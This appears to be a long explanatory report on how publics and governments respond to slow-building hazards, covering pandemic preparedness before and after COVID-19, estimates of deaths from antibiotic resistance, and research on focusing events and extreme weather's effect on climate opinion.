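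Most of this happened again in 2020. The exercise was less useful as a guide to medical treatment because it simulated influenza, for which officials already had effective antiviral drugs and a stockpiled vaccine that could serve as a first dose. They had neither for COVID-19. During the exercise, officials also thought federal disaster funds would probably be unavailable, but in spring 2020 President Trump declared a major disaster in every state. According to HuffPost, the *New York Times* reported that his administration had done little about many of the exercise's lessons. The final report on the exercise is dated January 2020, which left almost no time to act on it, though specialists had been warning of shortages since at least 2005.

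Event 201, a pandemic exercise held in New York on 18 October 2019, featured a fictional coronavirus that killed 65 million people in the scenario. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Event 201* describes how 15 leaders from business, government and public health, including the head of China's disease control agency, spent three and a half hours discussing and deciding how to respond. Axios' *What pandemic prep experts have learned from this coronavirus so far* (2020) called the fictional virus similar to the real one. The organisers disagreed in Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020), writing that they had made no prediction and that the figures behind their model did not resemble the new virus. They had chosen a plausible type of virus, but the exercise was not evidence that they knew a pandemic was near.

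The focus on influenza was reasonable, since it had caused every widely recognised respiratory pandemic of the previous century, but it left some countries poorly prepared for a coronavirus. In 2024 the official British inquiry into COVID-19 concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. After an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, in 2015, South Korea changed its rules so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency. In 2020 it was testing widely weeks before the United States. Some specialists had continued to pay attention to coronaviruses. WHO had put SARS and MERS on its list of research priorities, and the preparedness board noted in 2019 that there had been very little progress on vaccines and drugs for respiratory diseases other than influenza.

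### Public concern before the pandemic

Infection Control Today's *Poll Reveals Many U.S. Adults are Only Moderately Concerned* (2005) describes a Harris survey from August 2005, soon after Osterholm's articles. Blendon and colleagues at Harvard asked similar questions in January 2006, as did ABC News' *Poll* (2006) in March. CIDRAP reported another survey that April. The table gives the share of American adults who expressed concern.

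| Poll | Concerned about an outbreak | "Very" concerned | Worried for themselves or family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris, August 2005 | 51% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Harvard, January 2006 | 62% | 20% | 21% |
| ABC News, March 2006 | 66% | 26% | 41% |
| April 2006 poll | Not reported | Not reported | 35% |

The rise from January to March may mean little because the polls asked different questions. Harvard, for instance, asked about a pandemic in many countries, while ABC asked about the virus reaching the United States. Across the polls, most people were concerned but few were very concerned. In the Harvard survey, people were about twice as likely to worry about catching ordinary influenza (40 percent) as bird flu.

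Before COVID-19, the public was moderately concerned about pandemics but rarely had them in mind. People supported precautions when asked but were unlikely to demand them. More than half of the people in the Harris survey were unfamiliar with bird flu, yet about six in ten thought it essential or very important to stockpile antiviral drugs and spend public money on vaccines. When Gallup asked people to name the country's most important problem, hardly anyone named infectious disease in January 2020, but 45 percent named the coronavirus in April.

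The public and the medical experts disagreed less about the likelihood of a pandemic than about the harm it would do, which the experts expected to be greater. In the Harvard poll, 64 percent thought human cases in the United States were unlikely within a year. Most of the medical experts surveyed in 2005 also thought H5N1 was unlikely to start spreading efficiently, even within three years. Baruch Fischhoff, a co-author of the expert survey and one of the founders of the psychometric method, said the experts' estimates made it a bigger risk "than anything else we are facing".

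### Spending between alarms

In 2005 the US government was more alarmed than the public. President Bush asked Congress on television that November for $7.1 billion to prepare for pandemic influenza, and the head of the US foreign aid agency called bird flu the agency's main global priority. Congress approved about half the money at first, according to Minnesota Monthly's *The Pandemic Prophecy*, and added more in 2006. Morse (2007), in *The US pandemic influenza implementation plan at six months*, found considerable progress after years of "optimistic neglect", but also major gaps.

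Pandemic preparedness was then neglected again. Sandman had already noticed journalists asking what had happened to the bird flu scare, and he blamed specialists who had made a severe pandemic sound imminent. Congress approved more than $7 billion when the 2009 influenza pandemic began and about $5 billion during the Ebola epidemic of 2014, but paid less attention to routine work. The CDC's main preparedness grant to states fell from about $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2020, before allowing for inflation. During the 2009 pandemic, the federal government distributed about 85 million particle-filtering N95 masks from the national stockpile, and it never replaced most of them.

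The preparedness board called this a "cycle of panic and neglect". It estimated that most countries could reach an acceptable standard for $1 to $2 per person a year, or roughly $8 to $15 billion for the whole world. None of the 59 countries that had written national plans had fully funded them. The World Bank estimated that a pandemic like that of 1918 would cost about $3 trillion. If one happens every 300 years, the average loss is $10 billion a year, about the same as the cost of preparing. The financial losses from severe pandemics would therefore not clearly justify the spending on their own. The case is much stronger when it includes the lives lost and the smaller outbreaks that the same laboratories and clinics would help to stop.

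Governments seem to have been slower than the public to heed the warnings. A household could do little about a vaccine shortage, and most people already supported stockpiles. Ministers had the warnings, the cost estimates and the results of their own exercises. But voters paid little attention to pandemic preparation, so ministers could easily postpone the spending, and few people would notice until the next outbreak.

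### Reassurance in early 2020

On 22 January 2020, Global Health NOW's *What to Watch for in the Coronavirus Outbreak* (2020) reported that health officials were considering the possibility of a severe pandemic. Three days later a team at Imperial College London estimated that each infected person was infecting 2.6 others. At that rate, controls would have to prevent more than 60 percent of transmission to stop the spread (1 − 1 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 0.62).

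American officials were more reassuring. On 27 January, when the country had five confirmed cases, they described the risk to US residents as low, according to Axios' *Americans still have low risk of coronavirus infection, CDC says* (2020). MLO's *Officials say most Americans not at risk of coronavirus* (2020) reported that the health secretary, Alex Azar, called the virus a potentially very serious threat but said "Americans should not worry for their own safety". These statements were defensible as descriptions of the risk that week but were poor guidance for the coming months, because when the reproduction number is well above 1, the current case count is a weak predictor of next month's.

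Jennifer Nuzzo, an epidemiologist at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Congress on 5 February 2020, in testimony titled *The Wuhan Coronavirus*, that the virus was "spreading too quickly and too silently" for travel bans to do much good. She said it might already be circulating in the United States, HSToday reported. On 25 February, Nancy Messonnier of the CDC, who had called the risk low in January, told reporters that spread within the country was a question of when, not if, and that disruption to daily life might be severe.

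Four days later the surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks, saying they would not protect the general public. In 2005 both groups of experts in the Carnegie Mellon survey had named masks, hand washing and keeping people apart among the best hopes for limiting a pandemic, though the lead researcher noted that few studies had tested such measures. In 2020 the evidence was still thin enough for officials to contradict the experts' advice on masks, but they reversed their position in April.

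Gallup found in February 2020 that 36 percent of Americans were worried about exposure to the virus and 77 percent were confident the government could handle an outbreak. Much of the public's calm matched what officials were saying. Experts had for years been more worried than the public about pandemics, but in those weeks they disagreed more with each other than with the public.

### The index that ranked the United States first

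In October 2019 the Johns Hopkins centre and two partners published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States ranked first and Britain second, but Yamey and Wenham pointed out in *The U.S. and U.K. Were the Two Best Prepared Nations* that both then had some of the highest early death rates from COVID-19. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (2020) found a weak positive correlation (0.31) between countries' scores and their COVID-19 deaths per million in the first months, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates.

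Nuzzo, who co-led the index, had said early on that it showed no country was fully prepared and that all scored especially badly on health systems, according to PreventionWeb's *Health system preparedness critical to slowing spread of coronavirus* (2020). Ranking first therefore did not guarantee success. Comparing reported deaths can also be misleading, because countries that test more people count more of their COVID-19 deaths, so the best prepared can look the worst. Rich countries also have more old people, who are far more likely to die of the disease. In *Why Did the Best Prepared Country in the World Fare So Poorly*, Nuzzo and Ledesma (2023) found that better preparation was associated with lower mortality after adjusting for such differences, though the United States remained a clear outlier.

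Other studies partly support them. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared Britain and major European Union countries. Higher scores were associated with more deaths early in the pandemic (a correlation of 0.52), had no relationship with deaths by the end of 2020, and were associated with fewer deaths by July 2021 (−0.55). *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) corrected for unreported cases and found that a 10 percent higher score was associated with about 13.5 percent fewer infections in the first 100 days.

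However, the index may mostly measure wealth. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared scores from the index's 2021 edition with deaths above the normal level in 59 countries. Countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link weakened when rich and poorer countries were analysed separately. These groups were small, so the analysis could easily have missed a modest effect. Two parts of the index, early detection and the "risk environment", which covers factors such as political stability, still predicted lower mortality in 2021 after adjustment for each country's level of development.

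Experts had measured a country's equipment and plans better than its ability to make decisions quickly, and the index could not score how leaders would use those resources. The United States had excellent laboratories, but faulty CDC test kits and restrictive rules delayed wide testing for most of February 2020.

### After the emergency

Trust in American health agencies fell during the pandemic and has not recovered. In polls by KFF, a health research organisation, 83 percent of Americans trusted the CDC's information about the coronavirus in April 2020, and 67 percent did so that September. By September 2025 only 50 percent trusted its information about vaccines, though the questions were not identical. Republicans lost trust first, but much of the decline in 2025 was among Democrats, after Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary.

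Money has also become scarcer. In 2022 WHO and the World Bank estimated that poorer countries needed another $10.5 billion a year in outside funding to prepare for pandemics. The Pandemic Fund, created by governments that year to help fill the gap, began with about $2 billion in total. President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO in January 2025, and that May WHO's members approved a 2026–27 budget about a fifth smaller than its staff had first proposed. The same year the US government cancelled its contract with Moderna for an influenza vaccine that would have covered H5N1. It also cancelled about $500 million of other work on mRNA vaccines, the type that companies had developed fastest against COVID-19.

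WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but countries cannot sign it until they adopt an annex on sharing viruses and the products that come from them. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would give WHO access to 20 percent of their vaccines, drugs and tests during a pandemic, at least half of that as donations. In return, they would get quick access to samples and genetic data. The dispute over this exchange dates from the earlier alarm over H5N1, when Indonesia stopped sharing samples because it expected foreign companies to turn them into vaccines it could not afford. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board wrote in 2019 that existing rules on such exchanges covered only influenza.

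H5N1 has spread much further among animals. It reached American dairy cattle by early 2024 and had infected about 70 people in the United States by the end of 2025, most of them farm workers with mild illness. Worldwide, nearly half of the almost 1,000 people with confirmed infections since 2003 have died. The virus has not shown sustained spread between people, and the CDC has rated the immediate risk to the general public as low, the same wording officials used about the new coronavirus in January 2020. Public concern about disease has declined. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 60 percent called infectious disease a major threat, the lowest share for any of the five threats listed.

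## Antibiotic resistance: large estimated death tolls and little public attention

Antibiotics kill bacteria or stop them growing, but resistant bacteria can survive them. In 2019 antibiotic resistance caused about 1.27 million deaths, more than HIV or malaria, according to *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance in 2019* (2022), a study by the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance (GRAM) project.

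Deaths from resistant infections rarely have an identifiable victim or come from a single dramatic event. Medical records usually give only one cause of death. According to *Insights of SEDRIC, the Surveillance and Epidemiology of Drug-Resistant Infections Consortium*, when a patient dies of an infection caught in hospital, the record often names the illness that brought them there. The death of a cancer patient from a resistant infection can therefore be recorded as a death from cancer.

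### How resistance arises and spreads

Bacteria make occasional copying errors when they divide, and a few of these errors happen to protect them from a drug. They may change the part of the cell that the drug attacks, or help the cell to pump the drug out. The drug then kills the other bacteria and leaves the resistant ones with less competition. Suppose an infection contains a billion bacteria, 10 of them resistant. If the drug kills all the rest and the survivors double every hour, then after 27 hours there will be:

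10 × 2²⁷ ≈ 1.3 billion

The infection is as large as before, but the drug no longer works. Most treatments don't end this way, because the immune system often kills the last surviving bacteria.

Bacteria can also get resistance genes from other bacteria, even those of a different species. Many of these genes sit on plasmids, small loops of DNA that one bacterium can copy into another on contact. A plasmid may carry resistance to several drugs, so using one drug can spread resistance to the others. In 2015 scientists in China reported a plasmid gene, *mcr-1*, that protects bacteria from colistin, a drug that doctors keep for infections that few other drugs can treat. Chinese farmers had been feeding colistin to pigs to make them grow faster, and the scientists found the gene in bacteria from pigs and hospital patients.

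Antibiotics also act on the harmless bacteria in a patient's gut, which can later pass resistance genes to more dangerous species or spread to other people. Taking an antibiotic for a cold does no good, because colds are viral. Most of the harm falls on strangers, whereas a household that ignores a radon warning mainly endangers itself.

### Warnings since 1945

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, gave the best-known early warning in his Nobel lecture of December 1945. He described a man who treats his sore throat with too little penicillin and passes the bacteria, now resistant, to his wife, who dies. The streptococci in his story have still not become resistant to penicillin, but another common species, *Staphylococcus aureus*, soon did. At Hammersmith Hospital in London, 14 percent of *S. aureus* samples were resistant in 1946 and 59 percent were in 1948.

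For the next few decades, drug companies kept finding new antibiotics, so people had some reason to think new drugs would keep up with resistance. That became harder to believe as discoveries slowed. By 2014, nobody had created a new class of antibiotic for more than 25 years, according to KPMG's *The global economic impact of anti-microbial resistance* (2014).

In March 2013 Sally Davies, England's chief medical officer, called antibiotic resistance a "ticking time bomb" and said it belonged with terrorism among the threats the government planned for. The following year the prime minister, David Cameron, asked the economist Jim O'Neill to lead a review of antimicrobial resistance (AMR), a wider term that also covers resistance to drugs against viruses, fungi and parasites. In the World Economic Forum's *If leaders don't act now, drug-resistant infections could kill 10m people* (2016), O'Neill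 recalled that when he started, policymakers usually asked "What is AMR?" or why a finance minister should deal with a health crisis. Two years later, he wrote, governments of many kinds were engaging with the issue.

### How the O'Neill Review reached 10 million

The Review's first report, in December 2014, estimated that resistance could kill 10 million people a year by 2050. That figure came from KPMG's model, one of two the Review had commissioned. The other, in RAND Europe's *Estimating the economic costs of antimicrobial resistance* (2014), used seven scenarios to estimate economic losses. The Review's final report, in May 2016, put the current toll at more than 700,000, according to National Geographic.

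KPMG covered three common bacteria, along with tuberculosis, HIV and malaria. For the bacteria, it multiplied three numbers:

Deaths = infections × share resistant × extra risk of death from resistance

For bloodstream infections with *Escherichia coli*, it assumed that resistance added 30 percentage points to the risk of death. In a country with 1,000 such infections, 20 percent of them resistant, the sum is:

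1,000 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 60 deaths

KPMG then imagined four futures. In one of them, infections double and the resistant share rises by 40 percentage points:

2,000 × 0.60 × 0.30 = 360 deaths

The two assumptions alone make the toll six times as high. KPMG also assumed that nobody would develop any new drugs before 2050, and warned that its margins of error were "inevitably large".

De Kraker, Stewardson and Harbarth pointed out in *Will 10 Million People Die a Year due to Antimicrobial Resistance* (2016) that the figure of 10 million seems to rest on that scenario. They found no data to support any of the four scenarios, and the estimates of current deaths were also weak. The infection counts came from a European network that overrepresented large specialist hospitals. For countries outside Europe, KPMG mostly applied the European average to the local population. To estimate infections in the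 lungs, skin and urinary tract, it used ratios from two small studies, one of which included only four bloodstream infections with resistant *S. aureus*.

Some of these shortcuts probably made the total too high. If doctors test only the sickest patients, or those whose first treatment failed, the share of infections that are resistant looks larger than it is. Others could have made the total too low, since many poor countries have more infections per person than Europe. De Kraker and colleagues agreed that resistance needed urgent action, but thought that a frightening number without a margin of error could undermine the case for action.

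### Deaths from resistance and deaths with it

The estimated death toll also depends on what researchers assume would have happened without resistance. Suppose 1,000 people catch resistant infections and 200 of them die. If they had instead caught bacteria that the drugs could kill, 150 would have died, so researchers call the 50 extra deaths "attributable to" resistance. But if they would otherwise have had no infection, all 200 deaths count, and researchers call them "associated with" resistance.

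GRAM reports both figures because nobody knows which comparison is right. Some evidence on *S. aureus* suggests that resistant infections add to ordinary ones rather than just replacing them, in which case the attributable figure is too low. The table compares the 2019 study with GRAM's 2024 forecast, *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*.

| Estimate | Attributable deaths a year | Associated deaths a year |
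|---|---|---|
| GRAM, 2019 | 1.27 million | 4.95 million |
| GRAM, 2021 | 1.14 million | 4.71 million |
| GRAM forecast, 2050 | 1.91 million | 8.22 million |
| O'Neill Review scenario, 2050 | 10 million | Not estimated |

GRAM's 1.91 million is a closer match for the Review's 10 million than its 8.22 million associated deaths, because KPMG counted the extra deaths from resistance in bacterial infections. The 1.91 million is about a fifth of the Review's figure. Even that comparison is rough, because KPMG included HIV and malaria and assumed no progress, while GRAM left those diseases out and forecast the most likely future. *Mechanisms of antimicrobial resistance*, a review from December 2025, still mixes up the two measures. It cites the associated deaths for 2021 and then says the annual toll could double, "potentially reaching 10 million".

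GRAM used far more data than KPMG, including 471 million records for the 2019 study, and published its margins of error, with a range of 0.9 to 1.7 million attributable deaths in 2019. But it had to estimate figures for countries with no data, and the detailed records linking deaths to types of infection came from only 16 countries. GRAM also assumed that resistance to a given drug raises the risk of death equally everywhere and at every age. Policymakers often see the method as a "black box", according to *Antimicrobial resistance burden estimates from the bottom-up*.

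The forecast rise in deaths comes mostly from a larger and older population. GRAM expects deaths attributable to resistance to increase by about 70 percent between 2022 and 2050, but the age-adjusted rate to fall from 14.2 to 12.4 per 100,000 people. It forecasts about 39 million such deaths between 2025 and 2050, but not a general failure of antibiotics.

### What the public understands

WHO's *Antibiotic Resistance* (2015) describes a survey of public understanding in 12 countries, including Nigeria and Russia. In September and October 2015, 9,772 people answered 14 questions, online in seven countries and in street interviews in the other five. The interviewers filled quotas for age and sex so that each sample would roughly match the country's adults.

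Seventy-two percent of respondents correctly said that many infections were becoming resistant to antibiotics. But 76 percent, including a majority in each of the 12 countries, also thought that resistance happens when a person's body becomes resistant. That is a natural reading of the phrase "antibiotic resistance". If it were true, people who rarely take antibiotics would be safe, and 44 percent did think that resistance was a problem only for regular users. In fact, someone who has never taken an antibiotic can catch resistant bacteria from another person.

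Sixty-three percent of respondents nevertheless agreed that antibiotic resistance was one of the world's biggest problems, with national figures ranging from 27 percent in Barbados to 79 percent in Sudan. Seventy-five percent were worried about its effect on their own or their family's health. These figures suggest that the public was hardly less alarmed than scientists, but people tend to agree with statements that interviewers put to them. The survey also did not ask respondents to name their own concerns, so it provides little evidence of how prominent the issue was in their minds. Sixty-four percent expected medical experts to solve the problem before it became too serious.

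The European Commission's Eurobarometer survey of early 2022 covered more than 26,000 people in the EU. Half knew that antibiotics don't kill viruses, up from 43 percent in 2018. The share who had taken antibiotics by mouth in the past year fell from 32 to 23 percent, but the pandemic had also reduced other infections, so better knowledge can't explain the whole decline.

Experts disagree about whether patients should always finish a course of antibiotics. According to WHO, the 32 percent who would stop taking them once they felt better were mistaken. But in 2017 Martin Llewelyn and colleagues argued in the *BMJ* that there was little evidence for this rule, and that taking antibiotics for longer than necessary encourages resistance.

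### New names and awareness campaigns

In 2015, Wellcome, a British health research charity, interviewed members of the British public and found that they misunderstood "antibiotic resistance" and that "antimicrobial resistance" meant little to them. It recommended the term "drug-resistant infections", which attributes the resistance to the germ. After a 2019 study in seven countries, it advised campaigners to explain how resistance undermines ordinary medicine today and to avoid distant apocalyptic forecasts.

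In a WHO survey, 70 percent of respondents had heard of "antibiotic resistance", 44 percent of "antimicrobial resistance" and 21 percent of "AMR". In 2023 Eva Krockow and colleagues tested six terms on British and American adults and found that "AMR" and "antimicrobial resistance" were among the hardest to remember and the least likely to suggest a risk. A better name might help people notice the issue, but these studies did not measure whether it would change how people use antibiotics.

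The evidence on campaigns is mixed. France began a national campaign in 2002 with the slogan "Antibiotics are not automatic", and winter prescriptions fell by about 27 percent over five years. However, the programme also trained doctors and gave them quick tests for throat infections, and there was no comparison group. England ran a campaign of posters and magazine advertisements in 2008. Surveys before and after it, with Scotland as a comparison, found little effect on knowledge or behaviour.

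In 2014, Michael Hallsworth and colleagues ran a trial in England that tested both writing to doctors and informing patients. It covered 1,581 general practices that prescribed more antibiotics than most others in their area. Half received a letter from Sally Davies telling them so, and over six months they prescribed 3.3 percent fewer antibiotics than the rest, or about 73,000 fewer prescriptions. The researchers also sent some practices leaflets and posters for patients, which made no detectable difference. The letter had a small effect, but it cost almost nothing and did not depend on patients being worried about resistance.

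### Acting without public alarm

Governments can change how farms use antibiotics in the same way. In 2006, the European Union banned their use to speed up animals' growth. After China banned colistin for this purpose in 2017, the share of hospital patients carrying *E. coli* with the *mcr-1* gene fell from about 14 to 6 percent in three years. Shoppers have sometimes helped, for example by buying American chicken labelled as raised without antibiotics, but this required little effort, as with spray cans in the 1970s.

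The strongest evidence that deaths can fall without public alarm is that attributable deaths among children under five fell by about 60 percent between 1990 and 2021. GRAM links this mainly to vaccines, clean water and sanitation, which people want for other reasons. Between 1990 and 2019, the general decline in deaths from sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to infection, reduced associated deaths by more than growing resistance increased them. GRAM forecasts that better care and better access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths from 2025 to 2050, including many unrelated to resistance, and that new drugs against one major group of bacteria could prevent 11 million.

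Even a very successful campaign against unnecessary antibiotic use might save relatively few lives. *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption* (2026) estimates that cutting human antibiotic use by 10 percent would prevent about 38,000 deaths attributable to resistance each year, or roughly 3 percent of the total. The figure could range from 7,400 to 110,000, depending on which drugs people cut. In parts of Africa, where many patients can't get the antibiotics they need, a campaign to reduce use could do harm.

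Public understanding still matters where people can buy antibiotics without a prescription, because a letter to doctors can't reach those buyers. In the WHO survey, the share of respondents who got their last antibiotics from a doctor or nurse ranged from 56 to 93 percent across countries.

Public attention may matter most for funding new antibiotics. Doctors keep these drugs in reserve, so companies sell very little of them. The American company Achaogen won approval for one in June 2018 and went bankrupt less than a year later. Since 2022 Britain has paid companies a fixed yearly fee for access to certain antibiotics, however little it uses them, and it introduced the scheme without much public demand. But a US bill for a similar, much larger scheme failed in three successive Congresses, despite support from both parties.

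### The 2024 declaration and what followed

In September 2024, United Nations members agreed to reduce deaths associated with bacterial resistance by 10 percent by 2030, from the 2019 level of 4.95 million. An earlier draft also included a 30 percent cut in antimicrobial use in farming, but the final text gives no figure. GRAM's forecast suggests that the world will miss the target for deaths without further measures. According to Global Cause, governments also promised an independent panel to gather evidence, due to start work in 2025.

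*Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025* summarises WHO's latest surveillance report, which found that one in six laboratory-confirmed infections in 2023 was resistant to standard antibiotics. Resistance had risen since 2018 in more than 40 percent of the combinations of bacteria and drugs that WHO tracked. But 48 percent of countries did not report data, and about half of those that did lacked the systems to produce reliable figures. Where hospitals test only their most difficult cases, the true share of resistant infections is probably lower than the reported one. Without better data, it will be hard to tell whether efforts to reduce resistance succeed.

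In July 2025 the British government said it would end the Fleming Fund, an aid programme that helped poorer countries build laboratories to track resistance and paid for part of GRAM's work. Few voters are likely to notice such a cut, so it is easier for a government to make than a cut to hospital funding at home.

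## What sudden events do to public concern

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible event that draws public and political attention to a hazard. Such an event can raise attention, change what people believe, or change policy, but each of these can happen without the others. Antibiotic resistance has never produced a single dramatic event. One might make people take the problem more seriously, but it could also draw attention without changing beliefs or policy.

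### Downs, Kingdon and Birkland

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described five stages of American public attention to a problem, in an essay that Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reprints at length. At first some experts may be alarmed by the problem, but few other people have noticed it. Then a dramatic series of events, or some other cause, brings "alarmed discovery" and confidence that the country can soon solve the problem. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost and how many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. They then become discouraged or bored, or avoid thinking about it. In the last stage the problem gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programmes that governments created at the peak usually survive.

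American interest in ozone followed this pattern fairly closely from 1974 to the early 1980s, and the EPA's radon programme has long outlasted the alarm of the 1980s. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) found that the US government's organisational activity on an issue peaked at the same time as public concern or just afterwards.

People can still care about a problem after their attention to it fades. During the 1970s, Americans largely stopped naming pollution as one of the country's biggest problems, but support for environmental protection lasted, according to Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern*. Gallup's 2026 figure for concern about climate change is close to its record high, so that concern has not followed a single rise and fall either.

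John Kingdon, a political scientist, gave a different account in 1984, based on interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains his three separate "streams": problems that people want solved, policies that specialists have already worked out, and politics, which includes elections and the national mood. A "window of opportunity" opens when someone can join a problem to an available policy while the politics are favourable. Focusing events can open the window, but Kingdon thought they seldom worked alone. He also noted that a plane crash gets more attention than many scattered car accidents because it kills people in one place at one time. Deaths from resistant infections, like those from car accidents, are spread across many places and times.

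Kingdon defined focusing events broadly to include disasters, symbols that catch on, and policymakers' personal experiences, so both the ozone hole and President Reagan's skin growths might count. In 1997 Thomas Birkland narrowed the term to sudden, fairly rare events that are harmful or a sign of harm to come. The harm must also be concentrated in one place or group, and policymakers and the public must learn of the event at almost the same time. He called these "potential" focusing events because nobody can know in advance how much effect one will have.

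### When Birkland expects policy to change

In *After Disaster*, Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. One of his clearest examples of an event changing policy is the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill in Alaska, which broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. After the spill, environmental groups testified more often and mentioned it by name, while oil companies testified less and talked about spills in general. Nuclear companies were much more willing to discuss the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, which did no visible damage. They could present it as proof that their safety systems worked.

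An event is therefore more likely to change policy if advocates can show that existing policy failed and already have an alternative to offer. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, adds that severe harm and suddenness help, and that much depends on which institutions are responsible. Several events over time are more likely than a single one to create an opportunity for policy change.

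The table applies these conditions to the earlier cases. The first three judgements on COVID-19 follow DeLeo and colleagues.

| Case | Sudden? | Harm concentrated? | Did officials and the public learn together? | Was a policy ready, with strong backers? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone hole, 1985 | The news was, the loss was not | In place, but almost nobody lived there | Roughly | Yes, governments were already discussing limits | Montreal Protocol |
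| Watras house, 1984 | Yes | Yes, in one house and then one region | No, officials knew first | Only testing and advice | Official advice, which most households ignored |
| Heat and drought, 1988 | Partly | No, much of the country | Yes | No agreed way to cut emissions | Greater awareness, no US limits on carbon dioxide |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Fast, but with weeks of warning | No, worldwide | No, officials knew first | Partly, since most plans were for influenza | Huge relief spending, little prevention |
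| Antibiotic resistance | No | No | No, experts knew first | Yes for prescribing, less so for new drugs | Gradual controls without public alarm |

The Watras house fits Birkland's definition better than the ozone hole does, but it had much less effect. The ozone hole differed in that governments had already done work on a treaty and had few companies to regulate. Reducing radon required decisions by millions of households, and cutting carbon dioxide in 1988 would have affected nearly the whole economy. Five cases can't prove that a ready policy matters more than a dramatic event, especially since a policy is easier to recognise as ready once governments have adopted it.

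### Extreme weather and opinion on climate change

Extreme weather allows a better test, because it happens often and affects some people and not others. The results are mixed. A review of 73 papers published before 2019 concluded that the relationship between weather and climate opinions was still unclear, partly because researchers had measured both in so many ways.

Comparing people who have been through a disaster with people who have not can be misleading, since the two groups may have differed beforehand. Visconti and Young (2024) partly avoided this problem in *The effect of different extreme weather events on attitudes toward climate change* by following the same Americans through surveys in 2010, 2012 and 2014. They compared changes in opinion among people whose county had a federally declared disaster with changes among people whose county had none. This removes any fixed difference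 between the groups, provided their opinions would otherwise have moved in parallel, as they had before the disasters.

Respondents chose one of five statements, ranging from denying that climate change was occurring to calling for immediate action. Fires raised the average answer by 0.08 points, equivalent to 8 in every 100 people moving up one step. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.002 to 0.155, and the effect had disappeared by the next survey. Floods, hurricanes and severe storms had no detectable effect.

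Even the result for fires could be chance. Visconti and Young tested four kinds of disaster at two points after exposure. If none had any effect and the eight tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be:

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34

The study could also have missed larger effects on people who lived close to a disaster, because it counted everyone in an affected county as exposed.

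Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger looked more closely at distance in 2020, using Californian votes on environmental ballot measures. A recent wildfire raised support by 5 to 6 percentage points in neighbourhoods within 5 kilometres, and the effect faded to almost nothing beyond 15 kilometres. It was concentrated in Democratic areas and close to zero in Republican ones. Visconti and Young describe research with a similar pattern, in which residents of Democratic communities were more likely to connect a local disaster with climate change. People who already accept the connection can treat a fire as further evidence, while others may not link it to climate change at all.

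Repeated experience may raise concern more than a single event does. Cambridge Judge Business School's *How much climate change exposure do we need to change attitudes* describes a British study in which people who had experienced floods or heatwaves were more likely to expect climate change to affect the country within 30 years, but on average were not much more concerned about it and did not behave very differently. Concern rose significantly among people who had lived through several hot summers in a row. This rise is hard to reconcile with the American Twitter study, in which people stopped remarking on unusual temperatures after a few years, unless people can become more concerned about the heat while talking about it less.

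### The 142-country study

The largest recent study found a link between experiencing hazards and concern about climate change within countries but not between them. Dablander (2025), in *Climate hazard experience linked to increased climate risk perception worldwide*, analysed answers from 128,093 people in 142 countries to the 2023 World Risk Poll. People who said they had experienced any of 11 hazards in the past five years were more likely than others in their country to call climate change a very serious threat. For heatwaves, the difference was about as large as that between people with and without a university education.

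But people were not clearly more worried in countries where more of them had experienced such hazards. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Extreme weather shapes climate change perceptions worldwide* (2025), Oceania had the highest share of people who reported experiencing one, at more than four in ten, but South Americans were the most likely to call climate change a very serious threat. PreventionWeb's *A climate mismatch* reports that people are less worried in many of the places that climate change is likely to hit hardest.

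Dablander thinks the news media, political leaders and culture strongly influence how people interpret their experience. That would explain the difference, since people in one country share much of the same news and politics. Alternatively, people who already worry about the climate may be more likely to remember a hot week as a heatwave, which would produce a link among individuals even if heatwaves changed nobody's mind. A single survey can't separate these explanations, so the American panel study is better evidence about cause, although it covers only one country and its data end in 2014.

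Cologna, Meiler and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world*, studied 71,922 people in 68 countries, using records of where extreme weather had occurred rather than people's memories of it. Exposure to most kinds of extreme weather did not predict support for climate policy, but people who blamed climate change for extreme weather were more supportive. Ghasemi (2025), one of the researchers, suggests that news reports should link disasters to climate change more clearly, since many never mention the climate. This might increase support, but people who already favour climate policy may also be more likely to blame climate change for extreme weather.

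### Attention, belief and policy

Public concern does not always rise when more people are harmed. The share of people worldwide who said severe weather had seriously harmed them or someone they knew rose from 22 percent in 2019 to 27 percent in 2021. The share who called climate change a very serious threat stayed at 41 percent, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Experience of serious harm from severe weather increased from 2019 to 2021*. Some people may have become more worried while others became less worried, leaving the total unchanged.

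Attention is also a poor measure of harm. DeLeo and colleagues compared mentions of new diseases in the *Congressional Record* with worldwide cases from 1995 to 2020. They estimated that about 8 additional human cases of H5N1 bird flu in a quarter raised mentions by roughly a third, while 1.7 million additional cases of COVID-19 raised them by almost 70 percent. Members of Congress evidently responded to the potential harm from H5N1 as well as the harm it had already caused.

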